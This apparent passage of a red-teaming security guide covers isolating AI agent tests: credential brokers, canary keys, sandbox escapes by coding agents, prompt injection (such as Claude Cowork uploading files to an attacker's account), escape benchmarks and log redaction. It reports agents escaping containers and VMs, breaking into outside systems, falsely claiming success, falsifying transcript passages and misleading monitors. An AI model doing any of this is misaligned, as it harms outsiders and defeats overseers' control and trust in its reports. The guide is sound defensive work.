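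Hartman and Ganesan propose tying a token to a private key, which the service checks with each request, so someone who copies only the token from a log can't use it. Ganesan keeps the private key in secure hardware but has not yet built a full version of the design.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company once ran Claude's generated code in the same container as credentials. Relying only on narrow permissions would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with the tokens, and that guess becomes less safe as models improve, so Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

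A model API key also needs a spending cap, because a thief or an agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill. The tester can set a limit for the whole test account and a smaller one for each run. An email alert doesn't stop spending until somebody reads it and acts. If the provider's usage figures arrive late, a fast run can go over the account limit, so it helps to count requests as the agent sends them. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* limits how often an agent can send requests and how large they can be. These limits control cost, but a single request can still expose private data.

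A credential broker then keeps the token away from the agent. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one that puts a placeholder in the sandbox instead of the key. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host machine intercepts it and checks whether the destination is listed for that credential. If it is, the proxy inserts the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar proxy for the model tokens of agents on GitHub's platform.

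By default, Docker makes a stored service key available to every sandbox on the machine. A tester who wants one key per run has to assign each key to its own sandbox. Otherwise, the sandboxes share a key, which the broker hides without limiting the damage from misuse.

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI, on 27 September 2026, and all 16 of their security checks passed. A request to GitHub succeeded even though they found no key in the sandbox's variables, the usual credential files or the request as the agent's code had prepared it. The key also didn't appear in requests to three outside services that echo what they receive. This is useful evidence that the method can work, but the test was small, was run by the seller, and didn't cover redirects or an approved service that an attacker has taken over.

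One connection in their test failed because the broker put the key in a different part of the request than the service expected. No key leaked, but in an agent test this kind of fault could make a capable agent appear to fail the task. Testers should make one successful request through each connection before counting results.

Hartman prefers to give agents short-lived tokens directly where services support them, because a proxy adds a step to every request and all the agents stop if the proxy fails. The proposal is an individual's draft that was due to expire in September 2026, not an agreed standard. For red teaming, a proxy seems the better default, because testers are trying to make the agent misbehave and the extra delay is small compared with the time the model takes to generate replies.

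A broker also gathers many keys in one place. In March 2026, attackers put a credential stealer into the published packages of LiteLLM, a program many companies use to send requests to different model providers. Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign affected about 500,000 corporate identities. LiteLLM is also one of the proxies Anthropic suggests for adding credentials to an agent's requests. A tester can reduce the risk of a compromised broker exposing keys by running it on a separate machine, pinning its software version, and loading only the keys for the current batch. The firewall should block every other route to the services the broker covers, since an agent that finds a key elsewhere could otherwise bypass the broker.

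Canary credentials help catch keys that escape despite these precautions. The tester puts a different fake key in each run, in the places where a careless setup would leave a real one. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a related method, used to test 3,156 add-ons for agents. The researchers put fake keys in environment variables, configuration files and program arguments, with a unique marker for each add-on. If a marker turned up somewhere it shouldn't, they could trace it to the add-on and the run.

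If a test tells the agent to look for secrets, reading a canary may be part of the task, so the run should stop when there is an attempt to use the canary outside the exercise. Even if no alarm goes off, a secret may have leaked. The agent may have recognised the canary as a fake, or sent out a real key without touching the canary.

When the run ends, the tester should stop the agent, revoke its token at the service that issued it, and confirm that the service now refuses the token. This cleanup should happen even if the run or the harness crashes. Hartman warns that some services keep accepting a revoked token for a while because they have stored an earlier decision to trust it. A short expiry time limits that delay, and the tester can check the service's records to see whether anybody used the token after the run.

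### What an agent can do with a key it can't read

A broker prevents the agent from copying a key, but the agent can still use the key for anything the broker allows. If the broker in the email test forwards every message, a hidden instruction to send the inbox to a stranger will succeed even though the agent never sees the mailbox password.

Anthropic had this kind of problem with Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's files inside a virtual machine. The network rules let the machine contact Anthropic's service because the product needs it. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account on the same service. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the allowlist.

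Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function on it. It changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. A broker for agent tests should do the same and reject any credential it didn't supply, including one the agent found in a payload.

Signing keys have a similar weakness. With Docker's default settings, programs in a sandbox may be able to ask the host to sign with the tester's SSH keys, although they can't read the keys. A remote server needs only a signature to accept a login, so the agent could log in to any server that trusts those keys and that it can reach over the network. Testers should turn this feature off unless the task needs it, in which case they should load only a test key. Docker also tries to mask some secrets when a service repeats them in a reply, but warns that it can't catch every form.

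Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for an agent finding a key in its surroundings fell from 20 to 4, while that for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The smaller drop makes sense because a token that can delete files can still delete them when a broker holds it. All of these scores are the researchers' judgements, not measured rates.

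The broker therefore needs rules about requests as well as destinations. For the email test, it could allow the assistant to read one test mailbox and send at most 20 messages, all to addresses that the tester controls. Park and Gleason's proxy applies this kind of rule to requests to the blockchain node.

Hartman adds a rule that would suit hacking tests. The agent may give a reason for its request, and the system records it, but the part that decides whether to approve the request must ignore it. An agent that insists its target is simulated, as Mythos 5 did, can't use that claim to get an attack approved by a broker built this way.

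Human approval is less practical for a large batch of runs. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests mounted up. For 500 automated runs, it is better to refuse any request outside the rules and let the tester review the refusals afterwards.

Before the batch starts, the tester should send the broker one request it should allow and several it should refuse, such as a message to an outside address or a request with someone else's key. The allowed request is necessary because a broker with no working connection would also refuse the forbidden ones.

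## Test tools that run hostile content on the tester's machine

A credential broker keeps keys out of the sandbox, often by holding them on the tester's own machine. That machine also has the tester's editor, log viewer and logged-in accounts, and every test sends hostile material to it. After the email test, for example, the tester has the payload, the attachments, any files the assistant wrote, and a transcript that quotes all of them. If a program outside the sandbox runs any of this material or follows instructions in it, the attack affects the tester, even if the assistant resisted it.

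Even a sandbox that works perfectly may not prevent this, because it restricts only what the agent's code does inside it, not what another program later does with the agent's files. The tester usually starts that program, often just by opening a folder to see what the agent did.

### Seven findings in four coding agents

Researchers at Pillar Security spent several months looking for this fault in coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings in four products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could get around its sandbox without breaking it, just by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

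These products generally let the agent write inside the project folder and protect everything outside it. But a project folder contains settings for other programs, such as which copy of Python to use or which commands to run when the project opens. Programmers have relied on these settings for years, assuming that a colleague wrote them and somebody reviewed them. An agent that has read a malicious instruction can also write these settings, and the programs that read them run with the user's full permissions.

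| Fault | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The editor ran a Python interpreter that the agent had altered | Cursor | Fixed |
| The editor's path rules missed Git settings kept under an unusual folder name | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The editor ran commands listed in a project settings file | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
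| The sandbox allowed everything that its rules didn't expressly block | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
| The tool approved a Git command by its name, without checking its options | Codex CLI | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| The agent could send requests to Docker's control service, which runs outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

The first four are plain examples of the pattern. The Docker fault is closely related, because any program that can reach Docker's control service can use that service's wide powers over the machine. An agent that isn't allowed to access the host's files can therefore access them through Docker.

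The Codex fault came from a list of commands that the agent could run without approval. The command at fault normally just displays information, but does more with other options. Willison describes a similar flaw in an agent from the data company Snowflake, which treated a file-reading command as safe. A malicious instruction in a project's README file used that command to download and run malware. Snowflake has fixed the flaw, but Willison distrusts all such lists and prefers to assume that an agent's command can do anything its process is allowed to do.

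Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. That is a reasonable assessment for a programmer who works only on their own company's code, but not for a red teamer, who opens such projects every day and has often written the hidden instructions.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches. Only three companies make the four products, so Google must have issued one, presumably for Gemini CLI. Cohen and colleagues cite only one advisory for the Docker fault, which affects three products, so users of each product should check that its release notes mention a fix.

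Pillar sells software that watches for these handovers between an agent and trusted programs, so it gains if buyers worry about them. But the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the faults were real. The series doesn't measure how often attackers exploit them.

### Two flaws in the tools themselves

MCP Inspector is a tool for testing the servers that connect models to other software through MCP. The developer uses it through a browser page, and a proxy on the same machine starts the servers by running commands. In versions before 0.14.1, the proxy didn't check who sent it requests, so anyone who could reach it could have it run commands, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The entry rates the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same score, cause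 and affected versions.

Web pages open in a tester's browser can try to send requests to programs on the same machine, including a local proxy. A tester who was debugging one tool while a hostile page was open in another tab could have been attacked without running anything. The security company Tenable, which found the flaw, counted more than 38,000 downloads of the tool a week. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw in June 2025, but old copies remain in saved machine images and project folders, so it's worth checking which version a test setup starts.

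Terrarium, from the AI company Cohere, was a sandbox for running untrusted code. It ran Python inside a JavaScript program, and the main barrier between the two was a set of stand-in objects that the Python code could use. One of these objects was still connected to the rest of the JavaScript program, so code in the sandbox could escape and run commands. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) warns that an attacker could then read environment variables and reach databases and other services on the container's network.

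The "host process" in the note is the JavaScript program, and an attacker who gains root, or full administrator, privileges on it has them only inside the surrounding container. Getting from there to the machine itself would take another flaw or a careless setting, and the note treats that escape as possible but not certain. A tester who ran Terrarium directly on a laptop wouldn't have had the container as a second barrier.

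The official records conflict on whether version 1.0.1 fixes the vulnerability. CERT Coordination Center lists it as the patched version, while CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists it as affected. CERT Coordination Center is probably right, because it revised its note a day after the last update to the CVE record and explains what 1.0.1 is. The conflict makes little practical difference, since Cohere has archived the project and will issue no more patches, so testers should move to another tool.

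### Routes that testers overlook

A tester who wants to know what an agent did will naturally open the agent's project folder in their usual editor. Most of Pillar's findings concern what happens when the editor then looks for Python, scans for Git settings or runs a task. Many editors first ask whether the user trusts the folder. The correct answer after an agent test is always no, but people click through such questions quickly, so it is safer to look at the files on a machine where trusting the folder by mistake would do no harm.

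A shared folder can cause the same trouble before the tester opens anything. If the sandbox can write to a folder on the host, a file indexer, backup program or open editor may read each new file as soon as it appears. Copying the results out after the run lets the tester choose when a program first reads them, but it doesn't make them safe.

File formats such as Python's pickle and Ruby's Marshal save a program's objects so that it can rebuild them later, but a malicious file can run code when a program loads it. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* summarises the security company's history of attacks on Marshal, in which researchers spent a decade getting around successive patches. Filtering such files is therefore unlikely to be reliable. Results should be in a format such as JSON, which holds only data such as text, numbers and lists. Spreadsheets also need care, because a spreadsheet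 program may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, even in a plain CSV file.

Files unpacked from an archive can cause a similar problem. Willison describes an attack by security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's commands in place of the user. Claude unpacked an archive and ran ordinary Python code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive instead of the standard one it needed. Rehberger reports that this worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A reader of Willison's post pointed out that the model never obeyed a hidden instruction, so a defence that looks only for such instructions would miss the attack.

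Hostile content can also run in log viewers, many of which are web pages. If a viewer inserts the agent's output into its page as HTML instead of plain text, a script in the output can run with the viewer's access. It could then read other logs or send requests to an unprotected local tool, such as an old version of MCP Inspector. Even without a script, an image that loads from an outside server can reveal to the server's operator that somebody has opened the log.

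Even careful developers can fail to isolate hostile content. ChatGPT shows HTML that it generates in a restricted frame, which is supposed to keep the content away from the user's account. Willison reports that Parameter Labs, a security firm, found a way out of the frame through a maths keyboard in the surrounding page. An attacker could have stolen private data from a signed-in user who opened a malicious shared chat. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward. A quickly written log viewer for agent output is unlikely to be safer than ChatGPT.

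#### When an AI assistant reads the transcript

Large tests produce more text than people can read, so testers often have a model read the transcripts. But red-team transcripts contain text written to hijack a model. Suppose the email assistant ignores the instruction to forward the inbox. If the tester then gives the transcript to a second assistant with access to the tester's real mail, that assistant may follow the instruction and forward the real inbox.

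*The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, from Datadog Security Labs, describes an attack found by Pillar that uses such an instruction. An automated Gemini CLI job with special privileges read public GitHub issues, a kind of bug report, as part of its work, so an attacker could reach it by posting a malicious issue. The attack could expose a cloud credential on the machine running the job and lead to access to the Google Cloud project behind it.

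The assistant that reads transcripts should have no tools, no network access except to its own model, and no credentials it can use. An injected instruction can then do little worse than make the assistant's verdict wrong, which is still a problem if nobody checks the verdict against the command records and canary alarms. Screenshots need the same treatment as text. Trail of Bits has shown that attackers can exploit the way AI systems shrink images, so a picture that looks harmless to the tester may show the model an instruction.

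### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

Choosing a stronger sandbox makes it harder for hostile code to reach the tester's machine directly. The options differ mainly in how much they share with it:

| Where the code runs | What it shares with the host | What hostile code needs to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the tester's machine | The tester's account, files, network and kernel | Nothing more, because it is already there |
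| Ordinary container | The kernel, plus any folders or services the tester connects | A careless setting, or a flaw in the kernel or container software |
| Hardened container | The kernel, but with fewer functions and privileges available | A flaw in the parts that remain available |
| Ordinary virtual machine | The processor, the software that runs virtual machines, and many simulated devices | A flaw in that software or in the host kernel's support for it |
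| MicroVM | The same, but with very few simulated devices | A flaw in a much smaller amount of code |

The program gVisor can harden a container by handling most of its kernel requests, so that few reach the real kernel. According to Willison's summary, Anthropic uses gVisor for its chat website, restrictions built into the operating system for Claude Code on a user's own computer, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork.

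A strong sandbox still has the faults that Pillar found if it can write to a folder shared from the host. The table covers code that breaks out of a sandbox, but a microVM doesn't protect against an editor that runs a file the tester has copied out of the microVM.

#### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how well agents escape from containers. The researchers, at AISI and the University of Oxford, built 18 tasks around known weaknesses, of which eight concern container settings and software, six concern the kernel, and four concern Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers. In each task, the agent starts in a deliberately weakened container, knows that its goal is to escape, and has to read a hidden string from the virtual machine that runs the container.

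The string is the only measure of success, which is sensible because some models' reports of their own results were unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 falsely reported success in 87% of its failed attempts.

In the original tests, each model made five attempts at each task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They did well on the easiest tasks, which involved mistakes such as giving the container access to Docker's control service or to a writable folder on the host. Each succeeded in 40% of its attempts at medium-difficulty tasks, and neither solved any of the hardest. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

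The agents also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned. Two used the outer virtual machine's default login, which the researchers had forgotten to change. Any tester could make that mistake, because people rarely think of a temporary machine's login as a secret.

The original scores went out of date within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding. If it made all 90 planned attempts, it escaped in about 84% of them. The comparison with earlier models isn't exact, because Mythos Preview could use up to 40 times as much text per attempt, and allowing more text generally raised scores.

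The benchmark can no longer show improvement in models released since then, because no model can beat a perfect score. A low score would still be informative, but a high one wouldn't distinguish a model that knows the published weaknesses from one that can find new ones. The scores also don't measure the chance of escape from a well-maintained container, because every container in the test had a vulnerability. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

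#### Virtual machines and newer models

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a later experiment that also tested the outer layer. An engineer asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox. The engineer counts three escapes, and made the setup harder to attack after each of the first two. The first used a kernel flaw made public a few weeks earlier. The second combined two networking software flaws that the developers had fixed but that remained in the engineer's version of Linux. For the third, the engineer built the virtual machine software from the newest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours and found several previously unreported flaws.

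The first escape is doubtful, because the agent's attack froze the host before it could finish. The agent also started outside the virtual machine and could study the host, which an agent in a real test shouldn't be able to do. The host's owner had turned off some of the processor's protections, and the agent tried to exploit this but found the method too unreliable. It still found flaws in current software, so testers can no longer safely assume that an ordinary virtual machine will contain a model that is good at hacking.

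The agent did not escape from Firecracker, a microVM system designed to expose very little code, but it froze the host by exploiting kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed. One failed escape is modest evidence in Firecracker's favour. The freeze shows that an agent can ruin a test without escaping, since a frozen host stops every other run on it. Trail of Bits advises testers to turn off features they don't need, install updates quickly, limit how long an agent can work, and give it a fresh environment each time.

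### Is sandboxing enough?

Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, suggests in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that stronger sandboxes may not stop agents from influencing each other. Green starts with OpenAI's package cache, where agents left messages that changed what agents in other sandboxes did. OpenAI's researchers have also shown that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, though Green notes that nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

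Green argues that these are the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. One half is a payload that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the payload to another agent. The worm would be complete if email, Slack or shared documents replaced the package cache, and people's personal assistants replaced the test runs. Those assistants wouldn't have to break out of a sandbox, because their owners use them to send and read messages.

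The strongest reply is that the sandboxes in these incidents were bad. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quoted in July, believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable hacking tools. On this view, people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Green's own account supports part of this, since Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package server without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Letting separate runs write to the same cache is also a design fault, and it allowed those agents to leave messages for each other.

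This disagreement is part of a larger one. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely treated the year's incidents as a crisis of alignment, meaning that the models had the wrong aims. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and the security specialists'.

On sandboxing specifically, Ptacek's point is more useful for a test and Green's for agents in everyday use. A tester can usually remove every connection between runs, but the owner of a personal assistant can't remove its email without making it useless, so the owner has to limit what it may do with the email. CoSAI, an AI security industry group, makes the same distinction. It says a sandbox controls whether an agent can reach something, so separate permissions have to control what the agent may do there.

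Even a well-isolated test needs a channel to get its results out. The results go from a possibly hijacked agent to the tester's machine, and perhaps to an AI assistant that reads them. Green's argument applies to this last step, so the results need as much care as the sandbox.

### A working rule for results

The safest routine is to run the test on a disposable machine, move the results off it in one direction only, and view them in a form that can't run anything.

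The disposable machine should hold none of the tester's logins or files and share no folder with the laptop. For an agent that can hack, it should be a microVM on a fully updated host that does no other work. The tester deletes the disposable machine after each run and builds the next one from a clean recipe. This removes anything the agent has hidden in the settings, even if the tester didn't notice it.

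When the run ends, a small program outside the sandbox copies a fixed list of result files to a store and limits their size. The agent can influence the files' contents, but it can't choose where they go or add others to the list. The program should be able to add new results to the store but not read or change old ones, so that one compromised run can't damage the records of another. No data goes from the store back to the disposable machine.

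The tester then views the results in inert forms:

| Result | Risky way to open it | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | A viewer that treats the agent's output as HTML | Text, with HTML shown as ordinary characters |
| Terminal output | Printing the raw record in a terminal | Text without the hidden codes that control a terminal |
| Project folder | The tester's usual editor | A plain list of the changes to each file |
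| Web page | The tester's browser | A flat image that the disposable machine made |
| Spreadsheet | A spreadsheet program | Text, with formulas shown but not calculated |
| Saved program objects | Loading them in Python or Ruby | JSON, exported before the run ends |
| Archive | Unpacking it on the laptop | A list of file names and sizes |

The conversion has to happen on a disposable machine, because the program that turns a hostile web page into an image must open the page first. If the page takes over that program, its output may be hostile too, so the store should reject any file that doesn't match the expected simple format. Removing passwords and personal data is a separate step, since a plain text file can still contain both.

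Testers can check whether a viewer is inert by giving it a harmless sample, such as a line of HTML that turns the page red if the viewer renders it. They should repeat the check after each update, because a developer may add formatted output for convenience without thinking about hostile transcripts.

The routine slows some work. Testers can't browse the agent's project in their usual editor, and an image of a web page doesn't show what its buttons did. If they need to do either, or to rerun the agent's code to confirm a finding, they can send a copy to a new disposable machine, then delete that machine too.

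## Test logs that hold secrets and personal data

Investigators need complete transcripts to find out what an agent did, but the details they need most are often the ones a tester would want to delete. If an agent steals a session cookie from a stranger's website, the record of the theft includes the cookie. Deleting the record removes one copy of the cookie but may also destroy the only evidence that the stranger needs to be warned.

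### How Anthropic found a seven-month-old incident

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found the three break-ins it disclosed that month, all in Irregular's tests. An AI agent chose where to look. Anthropic says it used an agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

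The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, scanned them, and found the fourth incident, from January.

Other labs could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic hadn't known that these tests were online, so any list it made of runs that could have gone online was likely to have gaps. Network logs are a better starting point for such a list because they record connections regardless of what anyone believes about the test. Anthropic conceded in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

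Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts only after finding the fourth incident. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, many tests unrelated to hacking, and subagents (helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work). A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

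Finding the known incidents again is a useful but weak check, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it ran the scan. The second pass also relied on a model's judgement, and an agent's reasoning can mislead that model, as it misled Anthropic's monitor in the PyPI case. Testers who copy this method should have the reviewing model read the commands and results at least once without the agent's reasoning.

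### What Anthropic must have kept

The January incident could come to light in August because Anthropic had kept the transcript for about seven months. Under a 90-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted it by early May. Anthropic also had to keep transcripts that nobody had flagged. Before the incidents, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. A lab that reviews a random 5% of its runs has a 5% chance of reviewing an incident that happened in a single run, and three of Anthropic's four incidents involved one run each.

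The logs' contents mattered as much as their age. The first pass needed the addresses in the tool output, so it would have failed on logs that held only the agents' final answers. Anthropic had to know which systems its models had reached to warn the victims. Subagents' logs were worth including because a main transcript may hold only a summary of what a subagent did.

Saved alerts can't replace saved transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off the safety classifiers on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. The setting also stopped the recording of flagged messages, so only the raw transcripts could later show what the classifiers would have caught.

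The fourth incident also shows why these records are dangerous to keep. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (Van Ess, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing on what appears to be the same case. The model read one person's private information, collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anyone who read a complete transcript of that run could gain the same access.

### Following a token through a test

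If the email assistant prints a settings file containing a working token for its mailbox, the harness adds the token to the model's context with the rest of the tool output. Harnesses commonly send the model the whole conversation with every call, so a token printed at step 10 of 100 reaches the model's provider 90 times unless the harness shortens the conversation. The provider's terms determine how long it keeps those requests, and the tester usually can't delete them directly.

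Inspect also stores the token on the tester's side. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect logs every test, even one that fails or that the tester interrupts. By default, it writes the logs to a folder called "logs" inside the directory where the tester started it. Anyone who shares that directory or adds it to a code repository may share the token too. Retrying a failed test leaves the old log in place and creates a new one, which can reuse the finished parts.

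By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ends in an error. A tester can turn this off for successful calls but not for failed ones. Another setting removes images, which matters in browser tests because a screenshot can show a password that a text search won't find. Neither setting removes access tokens from ordinary tool output.

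A search of the raw log files, or of the main record alone, can miss the token because Inspect's default format is compressed and stores large or repeated blocks of content separately as attachments. A script that looks for the token should read the logs through Inspect's own functions, with the attachments restored.

A crash can add another copy of a secret to the logs. Inspect can include the values of the program's variables in a traceback, the list of steps that led to an error. UK AISI warns that these values may include API keys and advises testers to use the option only for targeted debugging.

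A model used as the scorer also receives part of the transcript, perhaps through a second provider. If its notes include the token, correcting the score later may not remove the token, because Inspect keeps a history of edits.

The log viewer reads the same folder by default (UK AISI, *Log Viewer*), so everyone with access to the viewer can see the token. Some teams also use outside analysis tools. Transluce's *Inspect* describes a helper that converts a whole directory of Inspect logs and uploads it to Docent, a tool for studying agent runs. Someone may then paste an excerpt that contains the token into a report, where every reader can see it.

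### Redacting at the point of capture

Cleaning up all those copies afterwards is slow and unreliable. It is better to remove the token as the harness records the tool output, before anything reaches the disk. The program that does this should run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it. The tester can give it the exact tokens issued for the run to search for, along with the usual patterns of API keys and cookies.

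Redacting the log doesn't remove the token from the model's context or the provider's records. To keep it out of both, the program has to redact the text before the model receives it. This doesn't interfere with the test if a credential broker handles authentication. To test what the agent does with a key it finds, the tester should plant a canary credential.

Instructor PHP, a library for programs that use language models, has a stricter method. Its safe mode replaces a tool's arguments and successful results with a hash (a short code computed from the data), the size, and an outline of the structure. For a string of text, the log shows only the length. Such a log reveals very little, but Anthropic's re-scan would have found no addresses in it. For agents that might reach outsiders, it is better to redact the secrets, including any tokens inside addresses, and keep the rest of each address.

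No filter catches everything, and outsiders' passwords are especially hard to recognise because the tester can't predict what they look like. Pillar Security's *Insecure Experiment Logging & Monitoring* recommends treating test transcripts like secrets, with restricted access, masking, tamper detection and regular review.

#### Keyed fingerprints

If the log says only that the program removed a token, an investigator can't tell whether the same token appeared again elsewhere. A keyed fingerprint solves this problem. The redacting program computes a code from the token and a secret key, then writes that code in the log in place of the token. The standard method is HMAC, short for hash-based message authentication code:

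HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) ‖ H((k ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here m is the token, k is the secret key padded to a fixed length, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a code of fixed length. The constants a and b are public, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and ‖ joins them end to end. With the same key, a token always gives the same fingerprint, and different tokens almost certainly give different ones.

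In this invented example, each run has its own mailbox token, and the log keeps the first 16 characters of each fingerprint:

| Run | Where the token appeared | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Output of a command that printed a settings file | mailbox token 4be19c07d2a863f5 |
| 112 | Request to the test mail server | mailbox token 4be19c07d2a863f5 |
| 340 | Request to a file-sharing site | mailbox token 4be19c07d2a863f5 |
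| 341 | Request to the test mail server | mailbox token e07a5512c98b3d46 |

Run 340 sent run 112's token to a file-sharing site. The two runs should have been isolated, so something must have carried the token between them. The tester can see this without storing the token. If a token later appears on a public website, the tester can compute its fingerprint and search the logs for the run it came from.

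Fingerprints can be shortened safely if enough characters remain. Each character has 16 possible values, so with 16-character fingerprints, the chance that any two of 10,000 different tokens share a fingerprint is less than one in 300 billion. With eight characters, the chance is about 1.2%.

An ordinary hash, which uses no key, would work just as well for matching repeated tokens. It would protect a long random token but not a guessable password, because an attacker who has the log can hash likely passwords and look for a match. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, so at 10 billion guesses a second an attacker could try them all in 21 seconds. Trying every 128-bit token at that speed would take about 10^21 years.

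With HMAC, the attacker can't test a guess without the key. Anyone who obtains the key can test guesses as easily as with an ordinary hash, so the tester should store the key away from the sandbox and the logs. The key must stay the same for the whole batch, or fingerprints from different runs won't match. Adding a new random value to each hash, as websites do with stored passwords, would also prevent matching.

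### Originals, access and retention

A faulty redaction rule can destroy evidence, so for hacking tests and others that could affect outsiders, testers should also keep the original logs, encrypted in a separate store. Staff can use the redacted copies for everyday work. Opening an original should require a second person's approval and leave a record of who opened it and why. If each run has its own encryption key, testers can delete a run by destroying its key, which also makes any backups unreadable.

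Keeping the original logs preserves the stolen data that redaction was meant to remove. The simple email test uses invented mail and a fake server that delivers nothing, so an investigator would find little in the originals, and the tester can probably do without them.

In February, METR (2026) said that only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see its transcripts, and that staff refer to unreleased models by codenames. Access rules like these protect data only if it is stored where the rules apply. In August, METR disclosed that a bug in its public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished results. The database behind the viewer wasn't supposed to hold sensitive model data, but some was stored there by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes that no attacker used it.

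METR now runs its public services in an environment separate from its internal systems. This is safer than filtering a database that also holds private records, because a faulty filter could expose them.

Given Anthropic's seven-month delay, testers should probably keep the original logs of hacking tests for at least a year. Storage costs are a fairly weak reason to delete them sooner, since UK AISI reports that recent versions of Inspect can make typical agent logs about ten times smaller. Personal data is a better reason, because the people concerned never agreed to take part in a test. Once the tester has warned them and finished the inquiry, it should delete their data and keep only a description of what the agent took. Testers can also list the outside addresses that each run contacted and keep that list for much longer. Such a list would have been enough for the first pass of Anthropic's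 re-scan.

#### What investigators and the public can see

Outside investigators need to see more than the public does. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, which gives METR a chance to find anything the company's own searches missed. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but limited their public report to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. They paraphrased other excerpts.

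Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI run, but in July it withheld the others to protect the victims. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The report leaves out the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but readers can't check Anthropic's claim that the effects were minimal.

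#### Revoking what turns up

If a log contains a working key, the tester should revoke the key before cleaning up the log, since somebody may already have copied it. If the key belongs to an outsider, the tester has to tell the owner. The tester shouldn't try the key to see whether it works, because that would be another unauthorised login.

In March 2026, an attacker stole a METR key from a researcher's agent dashboard rather than a log. The attacker used it for three weeks and consumed model credits worth about $600,000. The key had no spending limit, and METR's own tests use so much computing that the extra use didn't stand out. METR then replaced every credential on the compromised machine, which is the right response when nobody can be sure what else an intruder saw.

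### Checking the transcript against other records

An investigator also needs to know whether a transcript is accurate. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the OpenAI incident.

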